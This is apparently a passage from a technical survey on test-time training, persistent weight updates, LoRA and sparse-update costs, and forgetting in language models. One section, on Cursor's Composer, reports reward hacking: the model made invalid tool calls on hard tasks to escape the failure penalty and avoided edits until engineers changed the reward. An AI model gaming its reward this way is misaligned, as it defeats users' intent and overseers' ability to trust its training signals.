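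Only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network change during use. Also updating the attention, normalization and embedding layers made training the starting weights unstable. The backward pass can stop before it reaches the earlier blocks, which saves computation. In a model with 24 layers, updating only one or three stored too little information, and predictions became worse than those of full attention as texts grew longer. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve worked about as well.

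The main reasons for freezing most of the network are to keep it stable and reduce computation, not to prevent forgetting. To protect pretrained knowledge, Tandon and colleagues give each updated block a second feed-forward layer that never changes. Their main experiments don't show how much this layer helps.

With 3 billion weights, TTT-E2E predicted the text of books slightly better than a model with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed inputs of that length 2.7 times as fast. But most of its lead came from early tokens, including the first 1,000, which the model reads before making any updates. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because its starting weights only have to suit the text immediately ahead, since later updates will adapt them.

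The method is very poor at recalling exact details. In one test, the model has to find a passkey hidden in a long text:

| Length of text (tokens) | Full attention | TTT-E2E | Share of the text within the attention window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 46% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 24% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 6% | 6% |

TTT-E2E's success rate at finding the passkey was about the same as the chance that the passkey was in the last 8,000 tokens, so the weight updates apparently didn't help find it. The updates seem to store information that helps predict the rest of a book, and a random passkey is no use for that.

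Training can also be slow, because adjusting the starting weights requires gradients of gradients. At a context length of 8,000 tokens, in the usual range for pretraining, it took 3.4 times as long as with full attention, though at 128,000 tokens it was 1.2 times faster. Starting from an ordinary pretrained model might avoid most of the extra training time, but Tandon and colleagues left that for later work.

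Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, do start from an existing model. They update only the down-projection of feed-forward blocks, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits, once per chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens. For each token t in the chunk, the matrix changes by

ΔW = η vₜzₜᵀ

where zₜ is the activation entering the matrix and vₜ is a target built from the embeddings of nearby tokens, including the next one. If "Marlow" comes before "Street" in a text, a later "Marlow" produces a similar activation, and the matrix pushes the output towards "Street". This needs no backward pass through the network. However, the size of the change doesn't depend on what the matrix already returns, so a phrase that keeps recurring keeps adding to it.

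After some further training, the method improved a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on tasks with up to 128,000 tokens. Feng and colleagues also prove that a next-token target raises the score of the correct token and leaves other scores almost unchanged. But the proof assumes the updates from unrelated parts of the text cancel out on average, so it does not account for interference within the document.

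### Memory modules with a learned update rule

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a small network M that serves only as memory. The model turns each token into a key k and a value v, and M learns to return the value when it receives the key. Its loss is ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖², and its weights change as follows:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

This update is gradient descent with momentum (η), a learning rate (θ) and weight decay (α), except that the model learns during pretraining to compute all three settings from the current token. A token that the memory M predicts badly gives a large gradient, which the paper calls surprise, and so changes M more. The rest of the network, including the attention weights, stays fixed during use.

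Weight decay makes room for new text here, although it is a nuisance in masked training. If the decay rate α is 0.01 at every token, 37% of a stored change remains after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000, so the model has to set α close to zero for anything it should keep for long.

The Titans paper reports that its design works on texts longer than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unspecified.

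Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, extend the idea to several speeds by replacing each feed-forward block with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals, such as every 512 tokens for one and every 2,048 for another. If new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it. Their full design, Hope, combines this chain with a version of Titans that also updates the parts producing its keys, values and learning rates.

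The most relevant test used Llama 3 models converted to this design with 15 billion tokens of extra training. The models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. Ordinary in-context learning did far worse when the languages came one after the other than when there was only one to learn. A version with three extra memory levels lost very little. This is good evidence that using several update speeds reduces interference within a session.

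Memory modules still can't replace attention for exact recall. On a test with several items hidden in 16,000 tokens, Titans scored 8.2%, Hope 14.8% and an ordinary transformer 61.4%. A Hope model with full attention scored 60.8%.

Several papers from 2026 refine the update rule. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* trains the changing weights to predict the model's own internal activations at the next position. *Select-TTT* extends the method of Feng and colleagues by making the updates depend on the query. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* processes a whole chunk at once but keeps a separate learning rate and momentum for each token. Its models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, found over 90% of passkeys in texts eight times longer than those they trained on. Test-time training therefore does not always lead to poor recall, at least on the simplest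 recall test.

### Making the changes last

The changes described so far are normally temporary. *Nested Learning* points out that what a model learns through test-time training disappears with the context. A lasting update has to keep working after the context is gone, without damaging what the model learned before.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data. Given a passage, the model lists facts that follow from it, and a LoRA adapter trains on the list. To teach the model to write useful lists, they sampled five for each passage, trained an adapter on each and tested it on questions about the passage without showing the text. They then fine-tuned the model to write lists like the best one. Two rounds with 50 passages each produced these results for Qwen2.5 7B:

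| Training data | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's lists | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, so the form of the data matters a lot. Zweiger and colleagues think the lower scores with 200 passages probably come from interference between gradients. Interference doesn't explain why the untrained model's lists did slightly better with 200 passages, although the larger run also used five lists per passage.

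They also applied eight updates in a row, one for each new passage, with no protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. Eight updates is a very short sequence, but AlphaEdit collapsed only after thousands of single edits. Repeatedly merging LoRA adapters also risks forgetting.

SEAL is also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds to train and test one adapter, and it needs questions with known answers to learn which lists work. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check to SEAL that measures forgetting after each proposed update, then rejects or shrinks the update if the forgetting is too great.

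Another approach is to keep lasting changes outside the original weights. *Delta N-gram* (2026) uses a model that looks up entries in a table by short sequences of tokens. The table and the rest of the model stay frozen, and new information goes into a separate sparse patch that the model adds to the table. A trained network uses a forward pass to compute what to write to the patch, taking into account the patch's existing contents. Deleting the patch would restore the original model.

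Earlier experiments by the same group support writing only to the table. Training the table changed the model's internal representations of mathematical text by 26%, compared with 64% to 97% for LoRA. For code, the change was 15% for the table and 35% to 39% for LoRA. The change from training the table also didn't grow with the number of tasks. However, these figures don't measure how much ability the model lost.

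*WASP* (2026) keeps a separate adapter for each user, so one person's preferences can't alter the model for anyone else. It compares how well the adapted and unadapted models predict each new exchange, and updates the adapter only when enough evidence has built up that the adapter no longer fits. Each update processes all the waiting exchanges together, which also eases the problem of tiny batches.

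### What resetting achieves

Restoring the original weights removes all the interference built up since the last reset. If 10,000 steps all push the weights in the same direction, resetting every 1,000 steps cuts the greatest distance from the original weights to a tenth, and the harm from the curvature term to about a hundredth. But resetting also erases anything useful the model has learned. Tandon and colleagues mention a robot experiment in which never resetting gave a much larger improvement.

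*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) studies image classifiers that adapt to a long stream of corrupted pictures. Without correct labels, such a classifier trains on its own predictions and reinforces its mistakes, until it puts nearly every picture into a few classes. An earlier method prevented this collapse by resetting all the weights at fixed intervals, such as every 1,000 steps, but accuracy dropped sharply after each reset and took time to recover.

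Lim and colleagues reset only when collapse seems close. They average the classifier's outputs over a batch, convert them to probabilities p and compute

C = Σ p log p

With 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 if the predictions are evenly spread and 0 if they all fall in one class. When C rises above its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, where the damage usually starts. The method resets more layers the further C has risen. A penalty also pulls weights that mattered for earlier pictures back towards their past values. On the hardest version of one benchmark, Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method.

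A partial reset can therefore keep some of the learning. But a stream that suddenly shows only one kind of object would also raise C, so the method could wrongly detect a collapse. A language model writing open-ended text has no fixed set of classes to monitor, so it would need a different warning sign.

### Learning from users in a deployed product

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. The company announced this in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the model, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests. It releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline. Each cycle takes about five hours.

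These updates last, but they can change any weight and are not immediate. Jackson and colleagues explain that each update needs a large batch because the feedback is noisy. In their comparison involving real users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. They give no figures for forgetting.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar loop that repeatedly gathers experience from users, trains the model on a server and sends out a new version. There seems to be no public account of a product that makes lasting weight changes after every conversation.

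Cursor's experience with Composer shows why testing between versions matters. At first, Cursor discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers monitoring the model saw the number of edits fall and changed the reward.

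## What does a restricted update save in compute, memory and communication?

Restricting an update usually saves a lot of memory and network traffic but much less compute. LoRA needs about two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, because every training step still runs forward and backward through the frozen weights. Measured time savings are often smaller, and LoRA is sometimes slower than full fine-tuning. For a model with 8 billion weights, LoRA can cut the memory for weights, gradients and optimizer state from 128 GB to less than 30 GB.

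### Counting the arithmetic

Most of the work in training is multiplication by weight matrices. For one N × N matrix W and one token, full fine-tuning performs three operations, each with N² multiply-adds:

1. The forward pass computes the output, y = Wx.
2. The backward pass receives the gradient for the output, g_y, and computes the gradient for the input, g_x = Wᵀg_y, which the layer below needs.
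3. The backward pass also computes the gradient for the weights, g_y xᵀ.

Freezing W removes only the third operation. LoRA then adds two matrices with NR weights each, where R is the rank, and each matrix needs all three operations. The total is 2N² + 6NR, which Thinking Machines describes as slightly more than two-thirds of 3N². For N = 4,096 and R = 16, that is 33.9 million multiply-adds instead of 50.3 million, or 67.4%. At rank 256 it is 79%, and above a rank of about 680 LoRA needs more arithmetic than full fine-tuning. The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. These use no weights, so freezing W doesn't reduce their computation, and the percentage saving is smaller on long texts.

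Training only the top layers saves more, because the backward pass can stop at the lowest trained layer. If all layers are the same size and only the top quarter are trained, the forward pass takes N² operations in every layer, and the backward pass takes another 2N² in each trained layer. The average is 1.5N² per layer, half the 3N² of full fine-tuning.

A mask that selects weights scattered across all layers saves almost no compute. Backpropagation still has to reach the lowest layer, and ordinary software computes the whole weight gradient before the mask sets most of it to zero.

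| Weights trained | Multiply-adds, compared with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 256, all layers | 79% |
| LoRA, rank 16, all layers | 67% |
| All weights in the top quarter of layers | 50% |
| LoRA, rank 16, top quarter of layers | 42% |
| Scattered mask, ordinary software | 100% |

### Measured time

Fewer operations don't always take less time. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed three language models with 345 million to 1.5 billion weights on an A100 GPU. A forward and backward pass took 11% to 47% longer with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. These timings leave out the optimizer step, in which LoRA has far fewer weights to update.

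The slowdown comes mostly from moving data. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) calculates that multiplying by a rank-16 matrix takes about 16 arithmetic operations for each byte moved to or from memory. An H100 GPU can do about 295 operations per byte moved, so its arithmetic units are idle for most of the multiplication. In the paper's measurements, adding an adapter to a frozen layer of width 4,096 reduced the layer's speed by about 40% in the forward pass and 36% in the backward pass.

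By these figures, if each of the three large multiplications in full fine-tuning takes one unit of time, the LoRA layer takes roughly 1/0.60 + 1/0.64, or 3.2 units, compared with 3 for full fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues also wrote code that combines the adapter's small operations, so that large activations pass through memory fewer times. It made LoRA layers 1.27 times as fast on average, which would reduce the estimate to about 2.5 units. That would save about half a unit, which is half the saving expected from the arithmetic alone.

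*Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR* (2025) reports a similarly modest gain for models that recognize human activities. LoRA trained over 80% fewer weights than full fine-tuning but took only about 10% less time.

Scattered masks can also be slow, because GPUs are built for large, regular blocks of numbers. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested a matrix made of a low-rank part and a sparse part with 5% of its entries non-zero. When the non-zero entries were scattered, multiplying by this matrix with standard software was slower than multiplying by a full matrix. When they were grouped into 64 × 64 blocks and the multiplication used custom code, it was 2.33 times as fast.

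*BARTER* (2026) found the same on an iPhone 13 Pro Max. Each training step took 4,815 milliseconds for a small image classifier, 4,927 with RigL, which masks many of the weights to zero, and 1,805 with the paper's own method, which packs the remaining weights into smaller full matrices. These networks leave weights out instead of freezing them, but a scattered mask is hard for hardware to exploit in either case.

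Choosing whole columns is a practical compromise. Ko used a method called PaCA, which trains selected columns of the existing matrices, to fine-tune Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Training time | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 45.9% |
| LoRA, all layers | 7 h 17 min | 52.2% |
| PaCA, all layers | 6 h 4 min | 52.0% |
| PaCA, top three-quarters of layers | 5 h 16 min | 52.0% |
| PaCA, top half of layers | 4 h 19 min | 47.1% |

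PaCA saved time because it adds no separate modules. Not training the bottom quarter of the layers saved more time with no visible loss in performance, but training only the top half lost most of the improvement. These results come from single runs. Xu and Zhang also found that training whole columns of weights worked less well than training scattered weights.

A mask can also be fairly regular without any such rule. Iurada and colleagues' TaLoS masks fell mainly in the query and key matrices of attention, so software could skip much of the weight-gradient computation for other matrices.

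### Memory for weights, gradients and optimizer state

A common estimate of training memory, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) traces to *ZeRO* (2019), is 16 bytes per trained weight: two for the 16-bit weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for Adam's two running averages. A frozen weight needs only the two bytes for the 16-bit weight.

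At 16 bytes per trained weight, full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights takes 8 × 16 = 128 GB of memory. Rank-256 LoRA on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B trains 0.70 billion weights, so it takes 16 GB for the frozen model and 0.70 × 16 = 11.2 GB for the adapter, about 27 GB in total. At rank 16, the adapter takes 0.7 GB. Lowering the rank further saves almost nothing, because the frozen model already takes up nearly all of the memory.

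How much memory a mask saves depends on how the software handles gradients. If the mask trains 1% of the 8 billion weights, the precise copies and running averages for those 80 million weights take about 1 GB, and a list of their positions takes 0.3 GB. But if the backward pass computes and keeps a gradient for every weight, that adds 16 GB, bringing the total to about 33 GB, including the model's weights. Discarding the unwanted gradients one layer at a time reduces the total to about 17 GB.

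A developer can also save optimizer memory and still train every weight, by storing the optimizer state for only some weights at a time. *BAdam* (2024) divides the model into D blocks and trains one block at a time. Training M billion weights this way takes 2M + 16M/D gigabytes of memory, or 20 GB for 8 billion weights in 32 blocks.

These savings determine how much hardware a developer needs. Thinking Machines says full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. For a model with 70 billion weights, Zhu and colleagues give memory requirements of 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning and 142 GB for rank-16 LoRA. Compressing the frozen weights to 4 bits each cuts the memory they occupy to roughly a quarter.

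### Why activations still take memory

These totals exclude the activations that the forward pass stores for the backward pass. Activation memory grows with the batch size and the length of the text, and *CARE-LoRA* (2026) notes that it becomes the largest use of memory once an adapter has reduced the others.

Computing the weight gradient, g_y xᵀ, requires the layer's input x, but computing the input gradient, Wᵀg_y, does not. A training step therefore doesn't need to store x for the backward pass through a frozen matrix. However, as *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (2025) points out, attention, normalization and other nonlinear operations still need stored values even when nothing in them trains. The slope of a nonlinear function depends on its input.

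LoRA also needs x, because the gradient for its A matrix is (Bᵀg_y)xᵀ, apart from a constant. The variant LoRA-FA freezes A and trains only B, so it can store the shorter vector Ax instead of x. At width 4,096 and rank 16, that is 16 numbers per token instead of 4,096. However, *CARE-LoRA* argues that the adapter learns less well because freezing A fixes the input directions it can use.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) states as a general rule that the gradient only has to flow back through parts of the network that come after trainable parameters, so only those parts need stored activations. Training only the top layers should therefore save activation memory as well as arithmetic.

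Another option is gradient checkpointing, which stores only the input to each block and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, measured its effect on an iPhone 17 Pro. Without checkpointing, LoRA training peaked at 4.7 GB of memory on texts of 256 tokens, and the operating system stopped it at 512 tokens. With checkpointing, it needed 2.4 GB at 256 tokens and 4.1 GB at 1,024. Checkpointing made training 15% to 23% slower at equal text lengths.

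### Training on microcontrollers and phones

Small devices have so little memory that training may be possible only if the update is restricted. In *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory* (2022), Lin, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on a microcontroller. Their method included training biases, the numbers that a layer adds to its outputs. A bias can be trained without storing the layer's input, because its gradient is g_y.

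They measured how much training each layer improved accuracy, then searched for the best combination that fitted in memory. In one network, this meant training the biases of the last 22 layers and the weights of only six layers, with an eighth or a quarter of the channels in two of those six. Accuracy differed by no more than 0.2 points whether they trained the largest, the smallest or random channels, which is similar to the result for random masks in language models.

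At the same accuracy as a full update, Lin and colleagues' sparse update cut measured peak memory by a factor of 7 to 9. Applying each change immediately, so that the gradient could be discarded, raised that factor to 20 or 21. Training was 23 to 25 times faster, but that speedup came from both sparsity and better code. Lin and colleagues had to estimate the full update's time because it did not fit on the device.

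Later methods need less computation to choose which weights to update. *TinyTrain* (2023) chooses layers and channels on the device in 20 to 35 seconds, less than 4% of its training time. On a Raspberry Pi Zero 2, training took 10 minutes, compared with two hours for the full network. *AdaBet* (2025) chooses layers without computing gradients. Training a tenth of the channels in its chosen layers used about 74% less memory than training all of them, and accuracy remained stable.

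Updating an early part of a network can take less memory than updating the end. *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs* (2025) trains a small network that estimates distances from camera images. Updating one early decoder block took 1.2 MB, 2.2 times less than a full update, and was equally accurate. It also took 24% less memory than updating only the final block because the early block has smaller activations, even though the gradient had to pass back through more layers. Of the 835 KB in the training buffer, 373 KB held inputs to nonlinear functions in the two later blocks, which were frozen.

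In *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, Song and Tang (2025) fine-tuned language models of 0.5 to 4 billion weights on an iPhone 15 Pro Max using less than 1 GB of memory. Estimating gradients from changes in the loss avoids the backward pass and also uses little memory, but it needs 10 to 100 times as many steps as backpropagation.

Geyko and colleagues measured complete training runs on a phone, using a model with 3 billion weights compressed to 4 bits. Training a rank-8 adapter on one user's 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours and used 47% of a battery charge. The phone slowed to about half its initial speed within minutes as it heated up, so timing only the first few steps would have underestimated the total time by a factor of two.

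At first, 96% of the time in each step was spent on the frozen model. On texts of at least 250 tokens, the backward pass took 3.5 to 4.2 times as long as the forward pass, although the expected factor with checkpointing, based on the arithmetic, is two. Faulty code in Apple's MLX software for multiplying by compressed weights in the backward direction caused the slowdown. Fixing it made the whole run 1.47 times as fast. Nine of the ten other software packages examined had no fast code for this operation.

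The adapters themselves also slowed training more than their added arithmetic would explain. Rank-64 adapters on all seven matrices in each block added 4.3% to the frozen model's forward arithmetic but reduced training speed by 35% on 512-token texts, compared with the original setup.

Adapting only the last 18 of the 36 blocks cut the time per step to 57–60% of that for adapting every block, below the two-thirds expected from the arithmetic. Peak memory fell by at most 6%, because checkpointing had already removed most of the activations and the frozen weights stayed in memory. On a film-tagging task, these adapters kept 88% of the accuracy gain from adapting every block. In Ko's experiment, training half the layers kept only about a fifth of the gain, so the depth an update needs must depend on the task and the model.

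### Sending updates between machines

LoRA can save more time when training runs on many machines. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that LoRA's extra operations are most noticeable on a single GPU, while in distributed training the reduced traffic between machines can make training faster overall. Traffic falls most in federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and share only their updates. According to *FedQuad* (2025), LoRA cut each device's traffic per round from 1,355 MB to 6 MB for RoBERTa-large.

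Reinforcement learning systems often train the model on some machines and generate its answers on others, which regularly need the new weights. In one project spread over distant sites, sending a 62 GB model took 14 minutes on average. Even with full fine-tuning, systems can reduce this traffic by sending only the changed weights, because rounding leaves about 99% of the bf16 weights unchanged at each step.

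Miahi and Belilovsky developed PULSESync for this transfer. It compares the new bf16 weights with the previous version and sends only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. The receiver overwrites the old values with the new ones, reproducing the trainer's bf16 weights exactly. For a model with 7 billion weights, this reduces the transfer from 14 GB to about 140 MB. In training runs over the public internet, the transfer averaged 108 MB. Miahi and Belilovsky report a smaller reduction, about 79-fold, with their default compression setting.

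At 0.2 gigabits per second, a 140 MB patch takes 5.6 seconds to send, while a 14 GB full copy of the weights takes over nine minutes. If the machines compute for 50 seconds between patch transfers, they spend about 90% of their time computing. Each patch applies only to the version before it, so a machine that joins late or misses a patch needs another way to catch up, such as a full copy.

Traffic between trainers is harder to reduce, because the gradients are not sparse. PULSELoCo sends weight changes instead. Each trainer takes several steps alone, adds up the changes to its weights, and sends only those large enough to alter a bf16 value. It keeps the rest in a buffer and adds them to the next round's changes. With four trainers and eight steps per round, this cut each trainer's message from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. Compared with sending gradients at every step, it reduced traffic about 138-fold,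 but a factor of eight comes from communicating less often.

PULSELoCo sometimes learned more slowly at first, while small changes built up in the buffer, but it caught up by the end of training. The buffer has an entry for every weight, so a simple implementation would take another 30.5 GB of memory on each trainer. Miahi and Belilovsky tested PULSELoCo only on mathematics, with models of up to 7 billion weights.

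An adapter can be even smaller. A rank-16 LoRA adapter on every layer of an 8-billion-weight model has about 44 million weights, which take up 88 MB in bf16. Its size doesn't depend on the learning rate or on rounding.

### Serving many versions of a model

Adapters also save memory after training, because one copy of the frozen model can serve many of them. Ignoring the scaling constant, the layer computes Wx + BAx for each request. A server can compute Wx for a whole batch of users in one operation, then add BAx from each user's adapter. Thinking Machines notes that the serving programs vLLM and SGLang support this.

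For an 8-billion-weight model, 100 rank-16 adapters would take about 9 GB in addition to the model's 16 GB, while 100 fully fine-tuned copies would take 1,600 GB. This saving requires keeping the adapters separate from the model. Merging an adapter into the weights removes its extra computation, but that copy of the model can then serve only one fine-tuned version.

The same approach also saves memory with small models. Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* that 50 control networks for a robot arm would take 135.5 MB as full copies and 9.5 MB as a shared network with rank-8 adapters.

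Several adapters can also share a model during training. Zhu and colleagues trained adapters for different jobs together, which keeps each GPU busy when it would otherwise wait for the others. This and their faster code made training 1.29 times as fast on average as with the best earlier system for training several adapters.

### The cost of choosing what to train

Finding a mask takes compute before training begins. Scoring weights by their gradients needs a forward and a backward pass, so it takes about as much compute per example as full fine-tuning. Scoring the weights on 1,000 examples nearly doubles the total compute if the model then trains once on another 1,000, but adds only 1% if it trains on 100,000. Fisher scores are usually slower to compute, because they need the square of each example's gradient and a batch normally gives only the sum of the gradients. Iurada and colleagues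 also refine the mask over several rounds, and the lottery-ticket method needs a full fine-tuning run before it can choose the mask.

Choosing a mask for each example, as CiMEO does, takes additional compute and memory because its classifier has to run on every new training example and the optimizer needs a table of positions for each mask. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, storing less optimizer state doesn't by itself shrink the backward pass.

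The memory needed to store background statistics varies widely. Sparse memory finetuning stores one count for each of a million slots, which takes about 4 MB, and collecting the counts requires a forward pass over the background text. The fact-editing methods ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit need a statistic for every pair of activations entering each matrix they edit. In Llama 3 8B, 14,336 activations enter each of these matrices, so each layer needs a table of 206 million entries. In 32-bit format, that takes 0.8 GB per layer, or about 4 GB for five layers.

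AlphaEdit also has to decompose that table into eigenvectors. The work grows with the cube of the number of activations and comes to about 3 trillion multiply-adds per layer, times a small constant. Training an 8-billion-weight model on one token takes about 24 billion multiply-adds, so the decomposition needs no more arithmetic than training on perhaps a thousand tokens. That is a small amount if many edits share the decomposition, but a large amount for a single edit.

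Slower learning can add far more compute than any of this preparation. LoRA that does 67% of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning per step can take up to 1.48 times as many steps before it stops saving compute. On ordinary instruction datasets, high-rank LoRA needs hardly any extra steps. On raw code, however, rank-256 LoRA needed five times as much data as full fine-tuning in experiments by Biderman and colleagues. At 79% of the arithmetic per token, that is about four times the compute.

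## Does forgetting depend on which weights change or on how the outputs change?

Forgetting probably depends on both, because where the weights change determines which outputs change. Drift in a model's outputs on the new task predicts forgetting much better than the size of the weight change does. But models also forget far less when training leaves certain directions or components unchanged, and sometimes they learn the new task equally well. Much of the evidence on both sides is weaker than it looks, because a lower learning rate might have prevented most of the forgetting.

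### Forgetting as drift in the outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of older abilities. The supervised models lost older abilities as they improved, most steeply in mathematics.

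Their explanation is that forgetting depends on

D = average over new-task prompts x of KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

where π₀(·|x) is the original model's distribution over answers to x and π(·|x) is the trained model's.

One experiment tested this with about 500 runs per method on a small three-layer network that had learned to classify both digits and clothing. Further training used digits alone and accepted any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. Reinforcement learning could settle on any correct labels, while supervised training imposed an arbitrary choice, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

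Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives 40% to the label 4, 20% to 0, 20% to other even labels and 20% to odd labels, and any even label counts as correct. The nearest distribution that is always correct gives odd labels zero probability and scales up the rest to 50%, 25% and 25%. Its divergence from the original, KL(π‖π₀), is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. Supervised training with 0 as the only target ends up at a divergence of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, with the same accuracy. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers among those the model already gives, so it tends towards the solution closer to the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this for a simplified setting.

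They then fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting in the small network, using various measures of change:

| What changed | Measure | Variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | KL(π₀‖π) | 0.96 |
| Outputs | KL(π‖π₀) | 0.93 |
| Outputs | Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Activations | Two measures of distance | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Weights | Sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weights | Squared changes weighted by Fisher information on the old task | 0.58 |
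| Weights | Spectral norm (the strongest direction of the change) | 0.58 |

In the language models, KL(π₀‖π) gave a fit of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues blame the lower figure on noisy estimates.

Longer training increases both drift and forgetting, so a good fit between them doesn't prove that one causes the other. A better test changed only the labels. When supervised training used labels drawn from the nearest correct distribution, the network forgot less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks. The answers a model learns to give therefore seem to matter more than the training algorithm.

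Shenfeld and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it leaves most weights unchanged. Their float32 run performed equally well without any sparsity, so the unchanged weights were not what made reinforcement learning work. This rules out only the simplest explanation based on which weights change. Most of the weight measures in the table capture the size of a change but little about its directions.

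### Why drift on the new task can mislead

Drift on the new task does not, in general, determine how much a network forgets. In the three-weight network, two of the updates raised B's output to 0.5, but only one of them changed A's output.

So the relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues found must come from the way ordinary training moves the weights. One of their measurements supports this. In the small network, the steps that changed the new task's outputs most also tended to point in directions that increased the loss on the old task. Restricted updates are meant to change the new task's outputs without increasing that loss, so the relationship might not hold for them.

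*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL divergence measured on the old task's text sets an upper limit on how much of that task the model can forget. Penalizing divergence on the new task's text can prevent forgetting only if the two kinds of text are similar enough. Since nobody can test all of a large model's old abilities, a predictor of forgetting based only on the new task would still be useful.

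Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relationship. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights on instruction-following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. Reinforcement learning again caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. After training on general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks with supervised fine-tuning and none with reinforcement learning.

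They also traced the advantage to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases. Supervised training caused little or no forgetting when it used correct answers that the model wrote anew at the start of each pass, but answers written only once, before training, did not give enough protection.

However, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across all their models, methods and datasets, so a linear fit explains 27% of the variation. For example, a Qwen model lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0, while a Llama model trained on a different task lost only 6.9 points at 52.4. Some of this scatter may come from combining tasks with very different scales, since the divergences for supervised training on arithmetic puzzles were in the hundreds or higher. They also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples.

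In the two smaller models for which figures are listed, reinforcement learning always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But divergence was less reliable for predicting which of the two supervised methods would forget more. When the smaller Llama model was trained on general knowledge, the supervised method with a divergence of 39.3 lost 34.6 points, while the one with a divergence of 48.4 lost only 28.9.

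### Keeping updates away from the principal directions

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, argue that forgetting depends on where updates occur in weight space. They build on the finding that reinforcement learning mostly leaves the principal directions of the weight matrices unchanged, and their method, Subspace Tuning, constrains supervised fine-tuning to do the same.

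Let the columns of U and V be the k strongest output and input directions in a matrix's singular value decomposition. When the optimizer proposes a change ΔW, Subspace Tuning applies

(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

The right factor removes any new response to protected inputs, and the left factor removes any change to protected outputs. Suppose a 2 × 2 update has rows (3, 2) and (1, 4), in coordinates where the first input and output directions are protected. The projected update has rows (0, 0) and (0, 4). Projecting only on the right would also leave the 2, which could alter a protected output, and projecting only on the left would also leave the 1, which could respond to a protected input.

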